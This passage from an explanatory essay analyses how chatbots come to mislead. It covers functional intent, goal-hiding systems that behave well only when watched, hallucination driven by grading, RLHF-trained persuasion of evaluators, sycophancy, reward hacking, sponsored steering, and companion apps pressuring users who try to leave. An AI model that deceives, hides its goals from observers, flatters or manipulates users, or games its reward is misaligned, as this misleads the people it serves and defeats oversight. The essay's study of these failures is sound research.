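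This *functional intent*, meaning intent defined by behaviour, differs from functional deception. Suppose the shop tells the approval chatbot that a customer already expects her refund and has already left her rating. If the chatbot still promises the refund, it probably isn't doing so to make her believe she'll get it. It may simply have learned to say yes to refund requests. The promise is still functional deception because of the chatbot's training history.

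Smith and colleagues similarly distinguish *conditioned* from *complex* deception. A dog might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably only learned that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent believes and would act differently if the opponent knew the cards. The approval chatbot is probably more like the dog, while the concealment chatbot seems closer to the poker player because it gives customers the true policy when they can check it. Still, it might only have learned to say yes in text messages, without regard to what those customers can see.

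### Hiding a goal or having the wrong one

A system can also mislead its developers about what it is trying to do. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, contrasts a system whose goal has drifted from what people wanted with one that hides its goal. Two imaginary systems, Alpha and Beta, tend gardens for owners who want native plants in a natural style. Alpha learned the wrong idea of beauty from rated photographs, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and openly explains why. Beta understands what its owner wants, but its own goal is to save effort, and grass takes the least. It plants native flowers when the owner visits and goes back to grass afterwards.

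Young describes the difference with two measures from information theory. The *entropy* H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces that uncertainty. Let G be the goal the human intended (Young writes H for this too), A the system's actual goal and B its behaviour, with O = 1 when someone is watching and O = 0 when nobody is. In a well-aligned system, the actual goal carries nearly all the information about the intended one. With drift, it carries much less, or almost none, but the behaviour reflects the actual goal whether or not anyone is watching:

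I(G; A) ≪ H(G)

I(A; B | O = 1) ≈ I(A; B | O = 0) ≈ H(A)

When a system hides its goal, its behaviour under observation reveals little about that goal and more about what the human wants. Out of sight, this is reversed:

I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0)

I(G; B | O = 1) > I(A; B | O = 1)

I(A; B | O = 0) > I(G; B | O = 0)

Suppose there are many such gardens. Half the owners want a wild garden and half a formal one. Half the systems prefer grass and half gravel, regardless of what their owners want. The two goals then have 1 bit of entropy each and no mutual information. If the systems have drifted, each lays its grass or gravel openly, so its behaviour always carries 1 bit about its own goal. If they are hiding their goals, then during visits each plants what its owner wants, and its behaviour carries 1 bit about the owner's goal and none about its own. After the visit, its behaviour carries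 1 bit about its own goal and none about the owner's.

The example needs many gardens because the formulas don't work for a single system with a fixed goal. A fixed goal has no entropy, so nothing can carry information about it. Mutual information can also be high when goals conflict. If every system aimed for exactly the opposite of what its owner wanted, its goal would carry the full 1 bit about the owner's, and the first formula would show no drift.

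Young's remaining measure, I(B; O | A), is more useful for a single chatbot. It shows how much behaviour depends on being watched, given the goal. In the concealment case, "watched" could mean that the customer can see the returns policy. If half the customers write by text message and always get the false answer while the rest always get the true one, the measure is 1 bit. In the approval case it should be close to 0. But a high value can have an innocent cause, such as a text-message service that still uses last year's policy.

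Young admits that drift and hiding can look the same from outside, because an evaluator sees only what the system does while someone is watching:

P(B | O = 1, drift) ≈ P(B | O = 1, hiding)

Flattery illustrates this better than the gardens do, since a visiting owner would find tulips in one garden and native flowers in the other. A model might agree with a user's mistake because training has made agreement its goal, or because it has a better answer and holds it back to win approval. Young proposes an experiment with a simple simulated agent but reports no results, and doubts that anyone will ever be able to measure these quantities directly in a large language model.

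### Is the model only playing a part?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot can't literally set out to deceive anyone. The underlying model continues text plausibly. The prompt describes a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model supplies that character's lines. In their view, the character can have beliefs and intentions, as a character in a play can, but the model has none, and there is no true voice behind the roles.

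They still distinguish three kinds of false answer. A model may make something up, in which case its answers vary widely when someone asks again. It may play an honest character with outdated information, as when a model trained before the 2022 World Cup names France as champions. It will then give much the same answer each time, as the chatbot does in the stale-data case. Or it may play a deceiver. In their example, the model plays a dishonest car dealer with two buyers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer well, the model must deceive each buyer about what that buyer doesn't know.

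The dealer's answers depend on what each buyer will believe, which is the test for functional intent. Whether the intention belongs to the model or to a character it plays makes no difference to the buyers. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say, similarly, that if a chatbot tricks someone into sending real money, it is little comfort that the chatbot was only playing a role.

Role-play does matter when nobody is fooled. Smith and colleagues discuss a test in which the prompt casts the model as a secret agent, and the President asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it wrote the scene like a novel, describing its own stiff posture and calm face. If it took the person typing to be a fellow author, it wasn't trying to deceive that person. The customer with the headphones doesn't know of any role-play, so that excuse doesn't work for her chatbot.

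Shanahan and colleagues also wrote mainly about base models, which have only been through pretraining, and said it was unclear how later training would affect their account. A chatbot like the shop's has usually had a lot of this later training. If preference training gives a model the same misleading habit in every character it plays, the habit is hard to blame on any one role. Dung and Thormann (2026) also find that researchers use the term "role-play" in different and potentially contradictory ways.

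### One belief and one motive?

The test for intent compares what a system does in two situations, so it works only if the system's beliefs and goals stay the same while the outcome changes. With language models, they often don't. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and had great difficulty talking it out of this. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. But with the prompts from the secret-agent test, one request to stop role-playing almost always made it call itself Gemini again. Similar prompts can therefore either change a model's beliefs or merely give it a role to play.

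A model may also have no belief where a person would have one. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it sometimes names a different object that fits all its earlier replies, so it can't have settled on one beforehand. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four standards for counting an internal state as a belief: it should generally be accurate, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different domains and guide what the system does. A state that appears under one prompt and vanishes under the next would probably fail at least two of them.

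Motives are even harder to identify. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and work out its beliefs from there. Nobody has such a list for language models. Reducing the error score in training is no more a model's motive than spreading its genes is an animal's, since neither has that goal in mind.

Ward and colleagues give an example of how this can make the test give the wrong result. They asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, because it refused once the user said they already knew. The extra sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give avoiding harm more weight than being helpful.

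This is a serious problem for anyone applying the test, but it doesn't show that models have no intentions. People's beliefs are also vaguer than we tend to assume. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about which room it is in, yet we can still predict where they will look. To intend to mislead, a chatbot needs only the beliefs and goals that explain its answer in a particular setting. So it is safer to say that the concealment chatbot intends to mislead text-message customers about refunds than to say that it is deceptive in general.

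### Whose objective is it?

Even if a chatbot passes the test, the aim may have come from someone else. Shkolnikov compares a model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from the script. A prompt can supply a strategy in the same way, or bring out one that the model learned from its training data. He calls behaviour *agency* only if the system's own objective drives it. Apart from some randomness in sampling, training and input determine what a language model does, so an outside objective can always explain its behaviour. He knows of no experiment that rules this out, including his own attempt to trace the source of a deceptive strategy.

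His conclusion is narrower than it may sound. He defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with the intent to mislead and to achieve an objective. He allows that objective to come from outside the system, so a model could deceive without having agency.

Requiring that an objective be the system's own also rules out too much, because human aims have outside causes too. Upbringing, genes and employers all shape what people want. A salesman who lies to earn a commission didn't invent the commission, and he may have learned the lie from a colleague, but we still say he intended to mislead the customer. Shkolnikov says that even a Venus flytrap can have objectives of its own, held in an internal state that its surroundings don't fully determine. But natural selection gave the plant those objectives, much as training gives a model its habits, and a model's learned numbers are also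 internal to it.

Shkolnikov could answer that people can examine their aims and give some of them up, and that their aims usually last from one conversation to the next. This is a better reason to deny that a chatbot has agency, because a new system prompt can replace its objective instantly. But it concerns how firmly a system holds an aim and what it can do about it, rather than where the aim came from. A salesman who takes a new job may also change targets overnight, but he still intended the lies he told before.

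The script-reader and the salesman differ in how much they work out for themselves. The script-reader repeats someone else's words and may not understand them, while the salesman has only a target and chooses which customers to lie to and what to say. In the instruction case, the managers supplied much of the script, but in the concealment case the developer supplied only a reward for closing tickets. If the chatbot promises refunds to customers who can't check, and does so because they will believe it, it has found its own way to meet someone else's target.

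## How does training produce misleading output that nobody aimed at?

Most of chatbots' false statements don't require a strategy like the concealment chatbot's. Training adjusts a model to do better at something the developer can measure, such as predicting the next word of a document, scoring well on a test or winning a rater's click. True answers often do well on these measures, but sometimes a false answer does as well or better, and training can then favour it even though nobody wanted that. Whether anyone could have predicted this depends on the mechanism.

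### Facts that appear only once

A *hallucination* is a fluent false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pretraining rewards a model for producing text like its training data. In that data, a date usually follows the words "was born on", so the model learns to supply one even for people it has no information about. Unlike spelling and grammar, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can pick up from enough examples, so it can reliably give the right date only if that date was in its training data.

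Kalai and colleagues relate producing false statements to the easier task of recognising them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. Let *c* be the share of the mixture that the model gets wrong, by accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth. The probability that a statement it generates is false, *err*, then satisfies

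err ≥ 2c − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays the fraction is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps this gap small, since a model with a large gap could lower its error score by scaling those probabilities up or down. If both corrections are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the mixture will produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would imitate its training text very poorly and have a large δ.

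The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors at all, so cleaning up the data wouldn't be enough to prevent hallucination.

A base model's expected hallucination rate depends on the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. The argument builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, perhaps in an obituary, a base model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because many documents mention it. A developer can therefore predict which kinds of facts a model will get wrong and roughly how often, but not what answer a particular user will get.

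A small shop's returns policy is probably a fact of this sort, so a chatbot answering from memory might well invent the rules. In the stale-data case, the chatbot instead repeats a policy that was in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework has no separate notion of truth and counts as a fact whatever the source documents can contain. By that standard, a chatbot that repeats a withdrawn policy word for word isn't hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues class errors copied from training data as "garbage in, garbage out", although the shop's policy was correct when it was written.

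Rarity doesn't explain every hallucination either. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though publications tend to be mentioned in many places. A neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. DeepSeek-V3 also answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds instead of one, probably because models receive text in chunks of several letters. A related model that spelled the word out letter by letter got the right answer.

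### Grading that rewards guessing

Later stages of training are meant to correct these errors, and largely do. OpenAI's web summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can avoid many of the remaining errors by admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations on the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

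Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It can reliably answer 60 of them and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on all 40, it will get 10 right and 30 wrong on average.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 60 |
| 1 point | 40 | 60 |
| 3 points | −20 | 60 |

If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess that has probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L), so with a penalty of 3 points, guessing is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The model in the table would score better by admitting ignorance if the penalty were more than a third of a point.

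Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, even though o4-mini made far more errors. It answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer.

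They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice, and if its two answers to a question disagreed, it responded that it didn't know. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro this cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With one point off for each wrong answer, the remedy raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the question stated how wrong answers would be marked, the remedy raised all four models' scores at every penalty. Without it, even though the instructions stated the penalty, all four scored below zero when that penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

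This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it doesn't show how much hallucination they cause. Test scores affect a finished model mainly because people use them to choose data, methods and versions. Kalai, Nachum and Edwin Zhang wrote the 2025 paper at OpenAI, and a company like OpenAI can penalise wrong answers in its own training even if public leaderboards don't. The problem wasn't hard to foresee, since India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing.

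When a test is marked against an answer key, a wrong guess scores nothing, however convincing it sounds. Guessing still raises the score because some guesses are right, and the wrong ones are a side effect. On some tests, another language model does the marking and may accept a confident bluff, so a wrong answer can score a point by misleading the marker.

### Approval as the target

Human raters often have no answer key. In the usual form of preference training, the developer trains a second model to predict which answers raters will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. This training measures the raters' approval, although the developer wants good answers.

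Suppose 100 raters compare two replies about the opened headphones, a friendly yes and a correct no. Thirty of them know the shop's policy and choose the no. Of the remaining 70, who can't check, 60 choose the yes because it is better news, so the yes wins by 60 to 40. If training pushes a chatbot hard enough towards the higher-rated reply, it will say yes almost always, rather than 60% of the time.

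*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that preference training with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. The researchers then repeated the training on question answering and programming, but rewarded a model only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well, so its explanations were unconvincing and evaluators tended to mark its answers "unsure".

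The reward changed while the general method stayed the same, so the comparison supports the view that the persuasion came from rewarding approval. Nobody had to want persuasive errors for this to happen. The wrong answers that evaluators accepted are also functional deception, because training reinforced them for being believed. The models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how current chatbots behave.

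*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a wider loss of truthfulness, using Harry Frankfurt's idea of a speaker who doesn't care what is true. Its Bullshit Index measures how indifferent a model is to the truth, rather than how often it is wrong. The paper distinguishes four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. The shop's chatbot would be paltering if it answered the question about opened headphones by saying that most refunds arrive within three days.

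The researchers tested models partly on 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. They found that RLHF made bullshit significantly worse, and that having a model reason before answering notably increased empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). In a person, paltering usually implies an intention to mislead. Here the word can only describe the form of the output, because training for approval could favour a vague or selective answer without the model intending to mislead. A developer who only checked whether each sentence was true would miss the paltering.

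### Agreement and flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. One would expect it if raters like to hear that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so, on average, 49% more often than humans. This seems to mean percentage points, because on general requests for advice humans endorsed the action in 39% of cases and the models averaged 48 points higher.

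The models also endorsed behaviour that people had condemned. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. When shown statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.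 Being told that a reply came from an AI made people trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgement.

Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot. Preference training uses ratings of this kind, and Cheng and colleagues think that training on user satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. Their experiments show that people reward sycophancy, but the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings to see whether it became more sycophantic. Williams and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence with experiments in which training on user feedback taught a model to single out vulnerable users.

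The study was also limited to participants in the United States, and it had no neutral reply for comparison because people tended to take neutral replies as support. It concerns moral judgement more than fact. Telling someone that they treated a friend fairly can distort their view of what happened, but it is not a false statement in the way that promising a non-existent refund is.

Chatbots can also change their factual answers to agree with the user. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested chatbots on diagnostic cases with and without misleading cues. A simple cue lowered the accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude by 8 to 14.5 percentage points. A cue that carried authority lowered it by 19 to 32.5 points, with ChatGPT falling from 57.5% to 28.5%. Some of this may be reasonable deference, since a system that is right little more than half the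 time has reason to listen to a specialist, but the same deference makes it a poor check on a specialist who is mistaken.

Psychologists already knew that people like being agreed with, so developers could have foreseen sycophancy. Since 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model, any developer would find it hard to call sycophancy a surprise.

### Warmth without ratings

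Sycophancy can also appear when nobody rewards approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a model rewrite chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, then trained five models on the result. This training teaches a model to imitate examples, so no rater's approval was involved. The researchers instructed the rewriting model to preserve all factual details and technical accuracy, as shown in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). Some rewritten replies may still have contained errors, but the researchers clearly weren't trying to teach them.

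The warmer models nevertheless made more mistakes on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, with error rates rising by 7.43 percentage points on average. The 10 to 30 point rise reported in the abstract can't be the typical effect on plain questions. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief.

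Ibrahim and colleagues had expected something like this because people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship. Warm language in human writing therefore tends to go with avoiding contradiction, and a model that learns the language may also learn the avoidance. To test whether the extra training itself was the cause, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than before.

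A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the models trained to be warm did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one test. Asking for warmth in the system prompt sometimes had a similar effect, though a smaller and less consistent one. A shop that only wanted a friendly chatbot might therefore get one that is readier to agree with a customer's mistake about refunds, even without training a model.

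In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied tone while controlling whether the reply supported the participant. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how strongly participants felt they were in the right. Together, the two studies suggest that warmth causes harm mainly by changing what the model says, and less by making readers more gullible.

### Systematic and random error

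A chatbot that gets a question wrong every time has a different fault from one that gets it wrong now and then. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how much its answers scatter when it repeats the same task. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the model's error that comes from variance. It runs from 0 for a model that always fails in the same way to 1 for one whose errors are random.

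If a false promise about the headphones scores 1 and a correct answer scores 0, a chatbot that makes the false promise with probability p has a bias of p, a variance of p(1 − p), and a total error of p. A chatbot that makes the promise 80% of the time has an error of 0.8, of which 0.64 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance. Its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is therefore 0.2. If it made the promise only 10% of the time, its error would fall to 0.1 and its incoherence would rise to 0.9, so a more incoherent chatbot can be much safer.

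Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. The researchers infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the system to have. They classify *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't want, as bias. The approval chatbot's habit of saying yes is also bias. The method needs a well-defined right answer, so it would be hard to apply to the personal advice that Cheng and colleagues studied.

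Bias in this sense doesn't imply intent. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has a large bias and no variance. The stale-data chatbot is much the same, and counting its wrong answers can't show that it chose them for their effect on customers. Scatter doesn't rule out intent either. If half the customers of the concealment chatbot write by text message, pooling all the conversations gives an incoherence of 0.5, as if the chatbot were tossing a coin, even though its answer never varies within either group.

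Hallucination can be random or systematic, depending on whether one looks at the content of the guess or at the fact that the model guessed. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday when the right response each time was "I don't know". Training and grading encourage this guessing, so hallucination of this kind counts as structural distortion even though nobody could predict the particular date.

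The difference also affects which remedies work. Asking a model twice and rejecting answers that disagree catches many scattered errors, as it did in the SimpleQA experiment. But the stale-data chatbot would give the same withdrawn policy both times and pass the check. The shop would have to compare the answer with its current policy to find that error.

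## When have people engineered the manipulation?

Comparing a chatbot's answer with the current policy can reveal a false promise, but not what anyone at the shop wanted or knew. Sometimes that is easy to establish because someone wrote an instruction to mislead. In other cases, people gave the chatbot a target, such as sales or approval, and it learned to reach the target by misleading. Depending on what they wanted and knew, the people who set it may have acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, which are the Model Penal Code's four levels of fault.

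### Instructions to slant and conceal

The purpose is clearest when a deployer uses a system prompt to tell a chatbot, in ordinary language, what to promote and what to hide. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well such instructions work. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an eBook to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% when the books were only placed more prominently in search results. A "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, participants detected the steering less than 10% of the time.

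The purpose is clear here because the researchers wrote the instructions. The experiments show what such a prompt can do, but not how many companies use one. It is also unclear how much the participants lost. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that Salvi and colleagues also measured whether people would rather keep their book or have $1, and found that those the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it. A chatbot can manipulate people into a choice that suits them about as well as another. They may also have no false beliefs about the book, although a chatbot that hides its sales role gives them a false impression of its advice.

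Customers who suspect a slant may be able to remove it easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the effect in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. According to the paper, educating users would not solve that problem. Customers who don't suspect a slant also have no reason to make the request.

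### Dark patterns

Web designers were manipulating people long before chatbots could. A *dark pattern* is a design trick that gets people to do something they didn't intend, often for the company's profit. Some shopping sites label the button for declining an offer "No, I like paying full price". Some services let people delete an account only from a desktop browser. Someone had to write that label or impose that restriction, so the design is fairly good evidence of intent. A chatbot's sentences are weaker evidence because usually no person wrote them.

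Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for six such patterns in 14 language models:

- favouring the developer's own products (brand bias)
- posing as a friend to keep the user
- flattering the user
- claiming to be a person or to have human feelings
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text the user wanted summarised or rephrased (sneaking)

The researchers wrote prompts designed to provoke each pattern and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. Three of the tested models also judged all the answers, and one of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated its own model family more leniently on brand bias than the other two judges did. On average, the patterns appeared in 48% of conversations, with rates ranging from 13% for flattery to 79% for sneaking. The models are old, so these rates don't describe current chatbots.

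Kran and colleagues conclude in their abstract that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Their test can't show this, because it measured only answers to provocative prompts. The researchers had no access to the private system prompts of commercial chatbots, where a company might well put an instruction to favour its products. The most common pattern, sneaking, also has the least obvious commercial motive. A company gains little from changing the meaning of a user's paragraph, so some of the sneaking may be bad paraphrasing.

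Brand bias is more likely to have been designed. It appeared in 64% of GPT-4's answers to the relevant prompts but only 1% of Mistral 7B's. But a model could also learn to prefer its maker from its training text without anyone intending it. Models from the same company had similar overall rates, which Kran and colleagues think may reflect the company's values. They also mention shared training data, which would explain the similarity equally well.

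### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now".

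In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. In some, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in others it described its character physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

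The researchers then tested these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot instead replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, people sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the neutral reply. Curiosity and anger explained much of the effect, but enjoyment did not.

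In a separate experiment, people read a goodbye exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Pleading and physical restraint raised these ratings, but the "one more thing" reply had no significant effect. That reply was the most effective tactic, and it therefore carried little commercial risk, at least in the short term.

This is good evidence of what the messages do to people, but weaker evidence of what the companies wanted. De Freitas and colleagues say that future research should establish whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' prompts or further training, and whether the designers know how common it is. Character.ai advertises characters that its users create, so a possessive character may have been a user's idea rather than the company's.

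The mix of tactics doesn't look carefully tuned either. The curiosity hook was by far the most effective tactic in the experiment but made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies in the apps. Complaints about leaving too soon worked much less well but made up 34.2%. A company that had chosen its tactics to keep users longer would probably have used the hook more. Flourish didn't pressure users, which suggests that such messages are avoidable, though one app with a different purpose can't show why the others send them. A company that has read the study and still sends these messages can no longer claim ignorance.

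### Choosing the target but not the method

A developer who trains a model on ratings or sales chooses what to reward but not how the model earns it. In the 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues, nobody asked the model to manipulate anyone. In each round, the researchers collected its conversations with simulated users and trained it to give more answers like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down. The model had already been through safety training and rarely gave harmful answers at first. But when a slightly more harmful answer was also more popular, training reinforced it, and within a few rounds harmful answers had become common.

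The same process explains why the model learned to target a small minority. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 give a thumbs-up when the chatbot encourages a bad habit, and a thumbs-down when it doesn't. The other 980 do the reverse. A chatbot that encourages everyone gets 20 thumbs-ups, and one that encourages nobody gets 980. A chatbot that encourages only the 20 gets all 1,000, so training rewards it for finding any cue that identifies them. The model in the experiment learned to target these users even when their background information didn't describe them as gullible.

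Standard tests could easily have missed the problem, because the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Developers who train on user ratings have had a clear warning since the paper was published in 2024.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for customers, voters and readers. They told two small models to stay truthful while writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Simulated audiences compared two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the models on the winning versions. One training method also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

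The table shows the results for that version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, found misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
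| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The rate rose in five of the six cases, usually from a low level. The abstract's figure of 188.6% more disinformation refers to Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. Real people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

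In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A shop that had told its chatbot to be truthful could reasonably deny wanting that claim. But if its managers knew that training a model to sell can produce such claims and never checked the pitches, they might still have been reckless.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The main sources for the episode are two posts in which OpenAI explained its own mistake, so they are not independent.

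In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including ones involving memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

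Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its standard test results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those from the old one. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release checks measured it. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

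The company could have anticipated a weakness in the A/B test. Such tests counted thumbs-up ratings, and the update had used the same kind of rating as a reward. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the test was likely to count the flattery as an improvement.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

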